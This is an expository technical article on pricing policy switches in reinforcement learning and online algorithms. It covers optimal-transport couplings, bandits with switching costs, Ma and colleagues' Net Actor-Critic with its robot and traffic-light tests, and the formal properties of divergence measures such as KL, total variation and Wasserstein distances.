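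Borodin and colleagues compared an algorithm's total cost with that of the best sequence of settings chosen in hindsight. Apart from a fixed extra amount, the smallest ratio a deterministic algorithm can guarantee is $2n-1$, or 5 for the computer. Randomised algorithms can do far better when $n$ is large, because an adversary who fixes the running costs in advance cannot tell which setting the algorithm will be in. Bubeck, Cohen and colleagues (2018) proved in *Metrical task systems on trees via mirror descent and unfair gluing* that a ratio proportional to $(\log n)^2$ is achievable for every metric.

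### The cheapest way to move between two draws

A randomised algorithm has a probability distribution over settings at each step, just as a stochastic policy has one over actions. The expected cost of movement depends both on these distributions and on how each draw is related to the previous one. For given distributions, the lowest possible expected cost is the optimal-transport cost.

To prove this, let the current action $a$ be a draw from a distribution $p$, and let the next action $a'$ have distribution $q$. Whatever method the algorithm uses to pick $a'$, write $\Gamma(a,a')$ for the probability of the pair. Since $a$ has distribution $p$ and $a'$ has distribution $q$, $\Gamma$ is a coupling of the two. The expected cost of the move is therefore the cost of a coupling, which cannot be below the minimum:

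$$\mathbb E[c(a,a')]=\sum_{a,a'}c(a,a')\,\Gamma(a,a')\ \ge\ \mathrm{OT}_c(p,q).$$

To attain the minimum, take a cheapest coupling $\Gamma^*$ and choose the next action according to the current one:

$$\Pr(a'\mid a)=\frac{\Gamma^*(a,a')}{p(a)}.$$

Multiplying the conditional probability of $a'$ given $a$ by $p(a)$, the probability of being at $a$, gives $\Gamma^*(a,a')$. The next action therefore has distribution $q$, and the expected cost is exactly $\mathrm{OT}_c(p,q)$.

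Cosson and Massoulié use this construction at every step of a run. Each draw has the right distribution, so the next step can start from it, and the algorithm needs to remember only its current setting. For a metric cost, the minimum expected total movement over a run is the sum of the $W_1$ distances between successive distributions. In recent work, such as *Online Algorithms via Minimax and Posterior Matching* (2026), the switching cost is defined as the Wasserstein distance itself, and the problem does not include individual draws.

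Suppose the speed controller's throttle wears by one unit for every km/h of difference between consecutive actions, and an engineer replaces $\pi_0$ with policy A between two decisions. To minimize expected wear, the controller chooses its next action based on its last one. If the last action was "no change", it repeats that action with probability 5/9 and picks 1 km/h with probability 4/9. After either of the other actions, it repeats that action. The expected wear is then $0.90\times\tfrac49\times1=0.40$, which is the transport cost. If the controller drew its next action independently of the last one, the expected wear would be 1.355, the cost found earlier for the independent coupling.

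If the engineer leaves $\pi_0$ in place, the transport cost from one decision to the next is zero. But a controller that draws afresh each time still wears the throttle, because two independent draws often differ:

$$2\,(0.90\times0.05\times1+0.90\times0.05\times10+0.05\times0.05\times9)=1.035.$$

Only repeating the first action forever would bring this down to zero. Each decision on its own would still have the probabilities of $\pi_0$, but one run in twenty would consist entirely of jolts. Repeating an action is harmless for a sleeping computer but would be dangerous for the speed controller. The controller would also no longer be following $\pi_0$, whose action probabilities in a given state do not depend on the previous action.

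### Learning while paying to move

In a *bandit problem*, a learner repeatedly chooses one of $k$ actions and sees only the loss of that action. Its regret is its total loss plus switching costs, minus the total loss of the best single action in hindsight. In *Bandits with Switching Costs*, Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013) studied the case where every change of action costs 1 and an adversary fixes the losses in advance. For a fixed number of actions, the switching cost raises the best achievable regret over $T$ rounds from order $\sqrt T$ to roughly $T^{2/3}$. Over a million rounds, this is an increase from 1,000 to 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. A learner that sees the losses of all the actions can keep its regret at order $\sqrt T$ even with switching costs.

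Dekel and colleagues proved the $T^{2/3}$ lower bound using losses that drift up and down together, while one action is always better by a small gap. A learner that stays with one action cannot tell whether its loss is low because the action is good or because all losses are low at the moment. It has to switch and compare losses that are close in time. If the gap is about $T^{-1/3}$, finding the better action takes about $T^{2/3}$ switches, and never finding it adds about $T \times T^{-1/3} = T^{2/3}$ to the total loss over $T$ rounds.

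The simplest way to achieve this rate is to divide time into blocks and use one action per block. It was not known whether this was the best method until Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, proved that the exact rate is lower by a factor of about $(\log T)^{2/3}$. Gan's algorithm switches at random times inside the blocks and gives more weight to losses observed next to a switch, where drift distorts the comparison least. For two actions and a million rounds, the factor is about 5.6, but the proof does not determine the constants, so the improvement in practice may be different.

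Charging by distance can make the problem much easier than charging the same for every switch. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Metric Movement Costs* (Koren, Livni and Mansour, 2017) gives the example of an ice-cream vendor who chooses a place on a beach and is charged for the distance walked. It shows that with $k$ actions and $T$ rounds, the best regret for any metric is, up to logarithms, the larger of $C^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ and $\sqrt{kT}$. Here $C$ measures how spread out the actions are, and is the largest value, for $r$ between 0 and 1, of $r$ times the number of balls of radius $r$ needed to cover all the actions. If all moves cost the same, $C$ is about $k$, and if the actions are evenly spaced on a line, it is a constant. With 1,000 actions and a million rounds, the regret is of order 100,000 for equal costs and 32,000 for a line, which is the same order as if movement were free.

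These algorithms also depend on coordinating successive draws. When the learner sees all the losses, *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026) obtains a regret bound of order $T^{2/3}(\log N)^{1/3}$, where $N$ is the number of options, for a learner that redraws independently at the start of each batch. "Lazy" sampling, which keeps the previous draw where possible, lowers the bound to order $\sqrt{T\log N}$.

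Bandit feedback makes it harder to coordinate successive draws, because the action drawn determines what the learner sees and therefore its next distribution. The transport argument above assumed that the draws did not influence the distributions. In *Bandits with Movement Costs and Adaptive Pricing* (2017), Koren, Livni and Mansour arrange the actions as the leaves of a tree. The learner usually redraws only within a small branch around its last action, so it makes large moves exponentially less often than small ones. Given the past, its next action no longer follows the intended distribution exactly, but Koren, Livni and Mansour prove a weaker property that holds on average and is enough for their regret bound.

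### Changing actions and changing the rule

Throttle wear is a cost of changing actions, whereas expert approval of a treatment policy is a cost of changing the rule that selects actions. Either can occur without the other. Over 1,000 independent decisions in the same state, an unchanged $\pi_0$ causes about 1,034 units of wear but needs no new approval. A revised policy that differs from $\pi_0$ only in states the vehicle never enters needs approval but causes no extra wear. Replacing $\pi_0$ with a policy that never changes the speed has a transport cost of 0.55 and ends the wear.

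The transport cost can measure movement, in which case it is the cost an algorithm incurs if it coordinates one action with the next. It can also measure a change of rule by comparing what the old and new policies would do at the same decision, which doesn't require coordinating any actual draws. An operator can add the last action to the state, as Koren and colleagues do when they describe their bandit problem as a decision process, and then include throttle wear in the ordinary reward. The cost of replacing the rule should then exclude that wear so that it isn't counted twice.

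## A transport-based price for replacing a policy once

Ma and colleagues study an operator who can change policy only once and must decide from the old policy's records alone. They released their model as a technical report in July 2024 and added tests on traffic lights in a February 2025 revision.

In the model, an agent has followed a known old policy $\pi_0$ for $K-1$ episodes of $H$ steps each, recording the state, action, reward and next state at every step. One episode remains, starting in a known state $s_0$. The agent can keep $\pi_0$ for that episode or pay a one-time price to switch to a new policy $\pi$.

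### Net value

Write $V^\pi(s)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ from state $s$, and $C(\pi_0,\pi)$ for the price of the replacement, in the same units as the return. The *net value* of the new policy is

$$V_N^\pi(s)=V^\pi(s)-C(\pi_0,\pi).$$

A policy is *switch-optimal* for $s_0$ if no other policy has a higher net value there. It need not have the highest return. A policy that earns 10 points less than the highest-return policy still has a higher net value if its switching cost is 15 points lower. The agent also benefits from switching to any policy whose net value exceeds $V^{\pi_0}(s_0)$, even if that policy is not switch-optimal.

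Whether a replacement is worthwhile depends on how long the new policy will be in use. A replacement that gains 10 points per episode and has a switching cost of 30 points is a loss over one episode but a gain over four. *The Challenger* (2025) studies when a company should switch to a replacement model that keeps improving as new data arrive. Waiting gives the company a better replacement but less time to profit from it. The one-time switching cost in that paper is the same however much the new model differs from the old one. In Ma and colleagues' setting, the agent cannot wait, but its switching cost depends on which policy it adopts.

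A switch-optimal policy may not exist even if the set of possible returns and the set of possible prices are both compact (closed and bounded), although Ma and colleagues state that this condition is sufficient. Consider a one-step task with two actions, which return 0 and 1, and an old policy that always takes the first. Dropping the first action entirely has a price of 1, because the operator has to dismantle its equipment, but using it less often has a price of 0. The possible returns run from 0 to 1 and the possible prices are 0 and 1, so both sets are compact. Taking the second action with probability p < 1 gives a net value of p, but always taking it gives 1 − 1 = 0. Every policy can therefore be improved on, so none is switch-optimal. With finitely many states and actions, a switch-optimal policy does exist if the price changes continuously with the policy.

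### Why the starting state matters

In ordinary reinforcement learning, one policy can be the best from every state. Subtracting a price for switching policies removes this property, as an example from Ma and colleagues shows. An agent in state $\alpha$ or $\beta$ can stay where it is or move to the other state, and it earns 1 whenever a step ends in $\alpha$. The discount factor is 0.99, and the old policy chooses each action with probability 1/2 at every step. A new policy costs 25 if it always takes the same action, 50 if it takes a different action in each state, and 500 if it chooses randomly in any state. No return can exceed 100, so a new random policy is never worth its price.

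| Policy | Price | Return from $\alpha$ | Net value from $\alpha$ | Return from $\beta$ | Net value from $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old policy | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always stay | 25 | 100 | 75 | 0 | −25 |
| Always move | 25 | 49.75 | 24.75 | 50.25 | 25.25 |
| Stay in $\alpha$, leave $\beta$ | 50 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Leave $\alpha$, stay in $\beta$ | 50 | 0 | −50 | 0 | −50 |

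If switching had no price, the best policy from either state would be to stay in $\alpha$ and leave $\beta$. An agent that starts in $\alpha$ can get the same return for half the price by switching to a policy that always stays, because it never reaches $\beta$, where staying is a bad choice. An agent that starts in $\beta$ would be stuck there under that policy, so it should either keep its old policy or switch to the more expensive one. These two options are equally good.

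The price applies to the whole policy, so the agent cannot find the best policy by choosing the best action in each state separately. The switch-optimal policy from $\alpha$ is not best after every first action. If the first step took the agent to $\beta$, always staying from then on would give a net value of −25, while the policy with the higher price would bring the agent back and give 49.

An operator who does not know the starting state can average the returns over the possible states and then subtract the price. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equally likely, the net result is 50 for both the old policy and the higher-priced new one, and it drops to 25 for always staying.

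### Paying the price in instalments

An agent learns the value of a policy from recorded transitions by using a recursion, in which the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. To apply the same method to net values, Ma and colleagues define a net Q-function, $Q_N^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-C(\pi_0,\pi)$, and the *net Bellman operator*:

$$(B^\pi Q_N)(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_N(s',a')\big]-(1-\gamma)\,C(\pi_0,\pi),$$

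where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action that $\pi$ takes there. The factor $1-\gamma$ appears because the net value of the next state already has the full price subtracted from it. Discounting leaves $\gamma C$ of that deduction, so the present step has to supply the remaining $(1-\gamma)C$. With $\gamma=0.99$, a price of 50 becomes a charge of 0.5 at every step, and the discounted charges add up to 50.

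Applying the operator repeatedly to any initial guess converges to the true net Q-function. If two guesses differ by at most $x$ at every state and action, one application leaves them at most $\gamma x$ apart, because the reward and the charge are the same for both. At $\gamma=0.99$, about 69 applications halve the error.

The recursion treats the task as endless, although the agent has only one episode left. This hardly matters for an episode of 1,000 steps, which accounts for all but about 0.004 per cent of the total discounted weight. An episode of 100 steps accounts for only 63 per cent, so a steady gain per step would look about 1.6 times as large as it is unless the calculation handles the end of the episode separately.

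### Learning costs and transaction costs

To define the price, Ma and colleagues borrow a distinction from economics between a *learning cost*, which is the cost of unfamiliar work, and a *transaction cost*, which is the cost of adjusting familiar work. If a company moves some employees to another department, it has to train them in new skills. The employees who stay may also need to rearrange their work, but this usually costs less. At a road junction, configuring new equipment is a learning cost, while updating the software of existing equipment is a transaction cost.

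To apply the distinction to a policy, the operator divides the actions into groups, so that actions in the same group need similar skills or equipment. In a given state, let $p_\ell$ be the total probability that the old policy gives to group $\ell$, and $q_\ell$ the total that the new policy gives to it. The probability that has to move between groups is $L$, and the probability that can stay within its group is $T$:

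$$L=\sum_\ell\max(p_\ell-q_\ell,0),\qquad T=\sum_\ell\min(p_\ell,q_\ell),\qquad F=c_l\,L+c_t\,T.$$

The weights $c_l$ and $c_t$ are the learning and transaction costs per unit of probability. For a finite list of states, the price of the whole policy is

$$C(\pi_0,\pi)=\sigma\Big(\sum_s\mu(s)\,f(s)\,F_s\Big),$$

where $F_s$ is the value of $F$ in state $s$, $\mu$ is a probability distribution over states, $f$ gives extra weight to states where a change is more disruptive, and $\sigma$ converts the total into a price. With other choices of $L$ and $\sigma$, the same formula also reproduces the global and local switching costs.

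Ma and colleagues prove that $F$ is the optimal-transport cost for a ground cost of $c_l$ between actions in different groups and $c_t$ between actions in the same group, provided $c_l\ge c_t$. If a group's total probability falls from $p_\ell$ to $q_\ell$, at least $p_\ell-q_\ell$ must leave the group, so every transport plan moves at least $L$ between groups. Moving more never lowers the total cost, because a move within a group costs no more than a move between groups. An optimal plan therefore moves exactly $L$ between groups and rearranges the rest within them.

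The condition on the weights is necessary. Suppose both policies give probability 0.5 to each of two groups, with $c_l=1$ and $c_t=5$. Then $F$ is 5, but a plan that swaps the contents of the two groups costs only 1.

### A fixed fee plus a distance between groups

All the old policy's probability either leaves its group or stays there, so $L+T=1$. Substituting $T=1-L$ gives

$$F=c_t+(c_l-c_t)\,L.$$

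$L$ is the total variation distance between the group totals, $\tfrac12\sum_\ell\lvert p_\ell-q_\ell\rvert$. The price in each state is therefore a fixed fee plus a multiple of $L$, which doesn't depend on how probability is distributed within each group.

The speed controller's actions can be split into two groups, with "no change" and "1 km/h" in the first and "10 km/h" in the second. Let $c_l=5$ and $c_t=1$. The reference gives the first group probability 0.95 and the second 0.05. Policy A gives them the same probabilities, because it only moves probability from "no change" to "1 km/h". Policy B gives them 0.55 and 0.45, so its $L$ is 0.40.

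| Policy | $L$ | $T$ | $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep $\pi_0$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Policy A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Policy B | 0.40 | 0.60 | 2.6 |

The formula separates B from A, which no f-divergence can do here. But it gives A the same price as no change, and that price is not zero. Both problems come from the ground cost, which is $c_t$ for any two actions in the same group, even when they are the same action.

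The difference in cost between A and B also depends entirely on the grouping. If the operator puts "no change" in one group and both speed changes in the other, A and B each move 0.40 of the probability between groups, and each costs 2.6.

The names of the two weights are also misleading. The transaction cost $c_t$ adds the same fee to every new policy, so it affects the choice among new policies only through the difference $c_l-c_t$. Raising $c_t$ while holding the learning cost $c_l$ fixed makes large changes cheaper relative to small ones. When $c_l=c_t$, every replacement costs the same.

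### How the decision rule treats the old policy

By the definition of net value, an agent that keeps $\pi_0$ should also subtract $C(\pi_0,\pi_0)$, which is 1 in the example. Ma and colleagues instead take the old policy's net value to be its ordinary return. Their final rule is to switch only if

$$V^\pi(s_0)-C(\pi_0,\pi)>V^{\pi_0}(s_0).$$

The rule exempts the old policy and turns $c_t$ into a fee for any replacement. This can be realistic. If an engineer has to visit a junction to install a new program, the visit costs the same however small the change. But the fee recreates a problem with the global switching cost, because a tiny adjustment within a group costs as much as policy A.

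The algorithm does not apply the exemption consistently. It evaluates the old policy with the same routine as the new one, and that routine, taken literally, also subtracts $C(\pi_0,\pi_0)$. The inconsistency disappears if $c_t=0$ or if the program sets the price of an unchanged policy to zero.

### Charging nothing for identical actions

An operator whose costs increase with the amount of change can repair the ground cost. Replacing an action with itself should cost 0, replacing it with another from the same group $c_t$, and replacing it with one from a different group $c_l$. If $c_l\ge c_t$, the optimal-transport cost then becomes

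$$F^*=c_t\,\mathrm{TV}(\pi,\pi_0)+(c_l-c_t)\,L.$$

This follows from a formula for transport on trees in *Tree-Sliced Variants of Wasserstein Distances* (Le, Yamada and colleagues, 2019). The tree here has one branch of length $(c_l-c_t)/2$ from the root to each group, and one twig of length $c_t/2$ from the group to each of its actions. The path between two actions in the same group uses two twigs, so its length is $c_t$. A path between actions in different groups also uses two branches, so its length is $c_l$.

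On any tree, the transport cost is a sum over its branches and twigs. Each contributes its length times the absolute difference between the probabilities that the two policies place beyond it. The twigs contribute

$$\frac{c_t}{2}\sum_a\lvert\pi(a)-\pi_0(a)\rvert=c_t\,\mathrm{TV}(\pi,\pi_0),$$

and the branches contribute

$$\frac{c_l-c_t}{2}\sum_\ell\lvert p_\ell-q_\ell\rvert=(c_l-c_t)\,L.$$

For the speed controller, the price is now 0 for keeping $\pi_0$, $1\times0.40=0.40$ for policy A, and $0.40+4\times0.40=2.0$ for policy B. The repaired price is lower than $F$ by $c_t(1-\mathrm{TV})$, the amount $F included for probability that did not need to move. The repaired price is also a metric if $c_l\ge c_t>0$, but not if $c_t=0$, because the distance between A and $\pi_0$ is then zero even though the two policies differ.

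Whether to switch policies depends on which price is used. Suppose every state is like the one in the example. The table then shows how much higher the return of A or B must be than that of $\pi_0$ for switching to be worthwhile.

| Pricing rule | Gain needed for A | Gain needed for B |
|---|---|---|
| $F$, also subtracted from the old policy | more than 0 | more than 1.6 |
| $F$, with the old policy exempt | more than 1 | more than 2.6 |
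| $F^*$ | more than 0.40 | more than 2.0 |

If A gains 0.7, an operator using the exemption would keep the old policy, while one using either of the other rules would switch.

The more general construction in the appendix of Ma and colleagues already allows a cost of zero for identical actions, although they do not use that option. It is slightly inefficient because, when probability has to leave a group, it takes it from all of the group's actions in proportion. For policy B, this removes about 0.021 from "1 km/h", which a further move from "no change" then has to replace. The resulting price is about 2.02, compared with the minimum of 2.0.

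The repair helps less with continuous actions, because the TV between two narrow bell curves can be close to 1 even if their centres are only slightly apart. $F^*$ is then close to $F$ again. The general construction also allows a ground cost that increases with the distance between actions inside each group, which avoids this problem.

### Net Actor-Critic

To search for a better policy, Ma and colleagues designed an algorithm called Net Actor-Critic. Its actor is a neural network that chooses actions, and its critics are networks that estimate the net value of those actions. It works as follows:

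1. Estimate the old policy's value from the recorded data.
2. Draw a batch of 256 recorded transitions. For each next state $s'$, let the actor choose an action $a'$, and compute the target
$$y=r+\gamma\min_i Q_{N,i}(s',a')-(1-\gamma)\,C(\pi_0,\pi),$$
where $r$ is the recorded reward and $i$ runs over slowly updated copies of two critics.
3. Adjust each critic so that its estimate for the recorded state and action moves closer to $y$.
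4. Adjust the actor to raise the lower of the two critics' estimates, averaged over the actions it might take in $s_0$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until a stopping rule applies, then switch if the new policy's estimated net value exceeds the old policy's estimated return.

Using the lower of two estimates guards against overestimation, a common problem when the data contain few examples of an action. The price adds little protection. If $c_t=0$, the actor can move probability to an action the old policy never took, and the price is zero as long as the action is in the same group. Ma and colleagues warn that critics tend to overestimate the value of actions missing from the data, and they cap the size of each update to keep training stable.

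Step 4 as written has a more basic weakness. The price lowers the critics' estimates by the same amount for every action, so it does not change which actions look best. The update formula has no separate term for how the price changes with the policy. Unless the program adds one, the price can affect when training stops and whether the agent switches, but it does not move the actor towards policies with a lower price. The formula also uses only the actor's choices in $s_0$, so behaviour in other states changes only because the same network produces the action probabilities for every state.

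### Tests on robots and traffic lights

Ma and colleagues tested the algorithm on three simulated robots that earn rewards for moving forward: Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper. For each robot they tried two kinds of old policy, weak and strong, with ten runs of each. The weak policies were random for HalfCheetah and Hopper and briefly trained for Ant. The strong policies came from an online version of Net Actor-Critic, and the researchers treated them as already switch-optimal. Each dataset contained a million transitions.

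The algorithm should switch away from a weak policy and keep a strong one. To check its decisions, the researchers also ran the old and new policies in the simulator and compared their measured values. In the table, a decision is confirmed if this online comparison led to the same choice. The learning cost $c_l$ was 5 throughout.

| Robot | $c_t$ | Net value of weak policy | Improvement (mean ± standard deviation) | Switches from weak policy, of 10 | Confirmed, of 10 | Switches from strong policy, of 10 | Confirmed, of 10 |
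|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0 | −14.2 | 58.2 ± 23.7 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| HalfCheetah | 0 | −60.5 | 18.5 ± 19.5 | 8 | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| Hopper | 0 | 15.6 | 27.7 ± 16.9 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Ant | 1 | −14.2 | 55.2 ± 23.2 | 9 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.1 | −52.8 | 24.1 ± 8.9 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Hopper | 0.1 | 17.0 | 52.0 ± 19.8 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

In the main tests, with $c_t=0$, the online comparison confirmed 54 of the 60 decisions. The decisions were least reliable on HalfCheetah, where three of ten were wrong when the old policy was weak. Even ten correct decisions in a row are compatible, at the 95 per cent level, with a true error rate of up to about 26 per cent.

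These cases were fairly easy, because the old policy was either very poor or already well trained. The price also had little influence. If it is a plain average of $F$ over states, it cannot exceed $c_l$, or 5 points, while the average improvements were between 18 and 58. A harder test would use an old policy that works reasonably well and a possible gain close to the price.

Ma and colleagues conclude from the runs with a positive $c_t$ that training is robust to the scale of the price. But under the same assumption about averaging, raising $c_t$ from 0 to 0.1 changes the price of any new policy by at most 0.1 points, while Hopper's average improvement rose from 27.7 to 52.0. The change in price is too small to explain that increase, so other differences between the runs must have had a much larger effect.

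The traffic test used a simulated junction where vehicles arrived at random. The agent observed the current state of the lights, the traffic density and the queues, then chose the lights' next configuration. Its reward was the average speed of nearby vehicles. The researchers tried three pairs of weights and recorded 100,000 transitions.

| $c_l$ | $c_t$ | Net value of weak policy | Improvement (mean ± standard deviation) |
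|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 21.9 | 7.0 ± 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 19.5 | 6.2 ± 0.4 |
| 10 | 1 | 21.9 | 6.4 ± 0.7 |

The algorithm switched away from the weak policy in every run, never switched away from the strong one, and made the same choice as the online comparison every time. The improvements hardly changed when $c_l$ increased twentyfold.

The stopping rule may account for this. After a minimum amount of training, it ended the search once the estimated net value had been more than 5 points above the old policy's value for two successive rounds. The improvements of 6.2 to 7.0 are just above that threshold, so they may show when the search stopped rather than how much the algorithm could have gained or how the price affected it. In the robot tests the corresponding threshold was 50 points, but other conditions could end training earlier. For an old policy with a negative value, two successive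 estimates above zero were enough to end training.

An operator who can run a few trials can use them to supplement recorded data. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a limited budget of real interaction to train several candidate policies further and identify the one that performs best. It seeks the highest performance without penalizing departure from an old policy, but an operator could subtract a price for switching from each candidate's measured return.

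Ma and colleagues did not compare their price with any other measure. They left out the global and local costs because those costs belong to online learning with finitely many states, and because a constant charge for every change gives the learner no guidance. They suggest that KL or total variation could hardly capture both kinds of cost while remaining optimal, but they tested neither as a price. They also did not test an ordinary offline learner that ignores the price until the final decision, and they do not state how they grouped the actions. A fair comparison would train policies under several prices and then charge them all the same independently measured cost, such as the delay to vehicles after a change of program.

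## Formal properties a measure of departure should have

An operator can compare measures even without experiments that test them as prices, by listing the properties a price or a safeguard needs and checking which measures have them. No measure has all of these properties, because some are incompatible with others.

### Zero for an unchanged policy and for no other

A measure of departure should be zero when the policy is unchanged. If it is positive, it assigns a switching cost to an operator who has changed nothing, and a penalty based on it can push a policy away from a reference it already matches. The f-divergences and the Wasserstein distances have this property, but the uncorrected Sinkhorn cost and the price $F$ of Ma and colleagues do not. $F$ includes a positive term for probability that stays where it is.

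The measure should usually be positive for every policy other than the reference, or some changes would carry no penalty. *Metric properties of homogeneous and spatially inhomogeneous F-divergences* (De Ponti, 2019) includes an f-divergence that breaks this rule. Its $f$ is zero while the ratio $t$ lies between two chosen bounds and infinite outside them. With bounds of 0.8 and 1.2, a policy that keeps every action's probability within 20 per cent of the reference's is at distance zero. This tolerance might be useful for ignoring changes too small to matter, but if each new policy is compared with the previous one, 13 updates at distance zero can raise an action's probability from 0.05 to more than 0.50.

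The list of desirable properties in Hu and colleagues' paper, as printed, includes the stronger condition that policies at distance zero have equal network parameters. No measure of behaviour can meet this condition, because rescaling the weights around a ReLU unit changes the parameters but not the policy.

### Symmetry

An analyst who compares two robots in a team needs a symmetric measure. Neither robot is the reference, so the result should not depend on which one the analyst lists first.

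When one of the policies is a reference, there are good reasons to use an asymmetric measure. A safeguard should react more strongly when a controller starts to jolt its passengers than when it stops jolting them, because the first change is more worrying. Switching back may also cost less than switching. A city that installed sensors at a junction to run a new traffic-light program can return to the old program without removing them, so assigning the same cost to both switches would be wrong for at least one of them.

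A transport cost can reflect such differences through its ground cost. Suppose the ground cost is 1 per km/h for replacing a change of speed with a larger one, and 0.1 per km/h for replacing it with a smaller one. The transport cost is then 4.0 from $\pi_0$ to policy B and 0.40 in the other direction. It still obeys the triangle inequality as long as the ground cost does.

KL is asymmetric for a different reason. It depends on which actions are rare. This asymmetry is useful for judging how well data support a policy, but it doesn't show whether switching back has a lower switching cost.

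### The triangle inequality

A price that obeys the triangle inequality gives no discount for splitting a change into stages. KL gives a very large one. Take a choice between two actions, and let the probability of the first fall from 0.5 to 0.1. With the old policy named first, the divergence is

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9}\approx0.511.$$

With an intermediate stop at 0.25, the KL divergence is 0.144 for the first stage and 0.092 for the second, a total of 0.236. The table also gives the total for 100 equal steps and compares KL with three other measures.

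| Measure | One step | Two steps, through 0.25 | 100 equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, old policy first | 0.511 | 0.236 | 0.0044 |
| Squared Hellinger distance, $H^2$ | 0.106 | 0.054 | 0.0011 |
| Hellinger distance, $H$ | 0.325 | 0.327 | 0.328 |
| Total variation | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The total KL shrinks when a change is split into smaller steps because KL is roughly proportional to the square of a small change. Halving the step size divides the KL of each step by about four and only doubles the number of steps. For $n$ equal steps the total is about $0.44/n$, which tends to zero as $n$ grows.

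An operator who charged by KL would therefore collect almost nothing from a developer who changed a policy a little at a time. A limit on each update has the same weakness, since none of the 100 steps exceeds 0.0001 nats, yet together they cut the action's probability from 0.5 to 0.1. The sum of the recorded KL values doesn't bound the drift unless the engineer also knows the number of updates. If $n$ updates have KL values that sum to $S$, Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation between the first and last policies by $\sqrt{nS/2}$, which here is 0.47, against a true value of 0.40. With a metric, the sum of the steps bounds the total distance regardless of the number of steps. Measuring from a fixed reference avoids the problem.

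Adding the two directions of KL makes the measure symmetric, but Bettini and colleagues note that it still violates the triangle inequality. In the example, the symmetric sum is 0.879 for the direct step, but the two steps through 0.25 total only 0.439.

Every f-divergence whose $f$ is smooth and curved at $t=1$ fails for the same reason as KL. Total variation avoids the problem because its $f$ has a kink there, so halving a small change halves the divergence. De Ponti proves that total variation and its multiples are the only f-divergences that are metrics. The proof repeatedly applies an operation that replaces the divergence between two policies with the smallest possible sum of the divergences between each policy and a shared set of weights. Applied to KL, this operation gives either the squared Hellinger distance or the Jensen-Shannon divergence, up to a constant factor, depending on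 the order of the arguments. It leaves a measure that obeys the triangle inequality unchanged, because no intermediate set of weights can bring the sum below the direct distance. According to *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009), total variation is also special because it is both an f-divergence and, like $W_1$, the largest difference between two policies' averages of a function, taken over a class of functions.

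Taking the square root turns some of the other divergences into metrics, including the squared Hellinger distance $H^2$ and the Jensen-Shannon divergence. *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023) reports that no power of KL is a metric.

Transport costs can also violate the triangle inequality. Under the squared ground cost, the transport cost between a policy that never changes the speed and one that always changes it by 10 km/h is 100, but ten moves of 1 km/h have a total cost of only 10. Taking the square root gives $W_2$, under which both routes have length 10. Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues (2017), in *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients*, call a measure like the squared cost a probability distance. It is symmetric and obeys a relaxed triangle inequality, in which the direct cost is at most $c$ times the sum of the costs of the two stages.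 For squared costs, $c$ is 2. With $n$ stages the factor grows to $n$, so the relaxed inequality gives little protection against many small steps.

The logarithm of the largest probability ratio, $\ln k$, is asymmetric but obeys the triangle inequality, because ratios multiply from one stage to the next. In the two-action example, the direct value and the total through the intermediate probability of 0.25 are both 0.588.

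### Finite values

A penalty for departing from the reference also needs to be finite, because no gain could justify an infinite one. This rules out $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_0)$ whenever the new policy might take an action that the reference never takes, since the divergence is then infinite.

A finite measure can still be uninformative. Total variation is 1 for any two policies that share no actions. Zhu and colleagues prefer transport distances in such cases because they still depend on how far apart the actions are.

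### Convexity

Under a convex measure, a mixture of two policies is no further from the reference than the weighted average of their distances. Suppose an operator tries policy B on a randomly chosen tenth of the fleet. The fleet's action probabilities are then nine parts $\pi_0$ to one part B. Under $W_1$, the trial costs 0.40, exactly a tenth of the cost of a full switch. Under $W_2$, which is not convex, the trial costs 1.81, or 29 per cent of the 6.25 for a full switch. Charging operators by $W_2$ would discourage small trials.

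Convexity also helps with optimisation. In a single state, expected reward is linear in the action probabilities, so after subtracting a convex penalty, any local maximum is also global. Over a whole task, the return is linear in the occupancy measure but not in the policy, so a convex penalty on occupancy keeps this advantage.

*Transport f divergences* (2025) lists convexity among the general properties of f-divergences. Transport costs are also convex, because a mixture of two couplings is a coupling of the mixtures. Taking the square root of $H^2$, Jensen-Shannon or the squared transport cost gives a metric but loses convexity. Total variation and $W_1$ are already metrics without a root, and they are convex.

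### Merging actions

Suppose a vehicle's log records only whether each decision was smooth (0 or 1 km/h) or a jolt. This log contains less information than the full record, so the departure measured from it should not be larger. This requirement, called the *data-processing inequality*, also covers processing that adds noise, such as an unreliable throttle.

All f-divergences satisfy this property. Policy A has the same probabilities as the reference in the coarse log, so $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_0)$ falls from 0.695 to zero. For policy B it falls only to 0.688, because almost all of the evidence for B's departure comes from the extra jolts.

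The straight-line distance between two lists of probabilities does not satisfy this property. If a policy gives each of four actions 0.10 less probability than the reference does, and each of four others 0.10 more, that distance is $\sqrt{8\times0.01}\approx0.28$. If a log merges the first four actions into one category and the other four into another, the distance doubles to 0.57, although the behaviour is unchanged.

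Whether merging actions can raise the transport cost depends on the ground cost the analyst assigns to the merged actions. If the log merges changes of 1 and 10 km/h and records both as 10, policy A's transport cost rises from 0.40 to 4.0. It cannot rise if the analyst sets the ground cost between each pair of merged categories to the smallest ground cost between a member of one and a member of the other.

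### Relabelling, and why it conflicts with similarity

Renaming the actions does not change what a policy does, so it seems reasonable to require that the measure not change either. *Transport f divergences* lists this invariance among the general properties of f-divergences. The invariance protects against the mistake that Hu and colleagues describe, in which distances depend on an arbitrary numbering of the actions.

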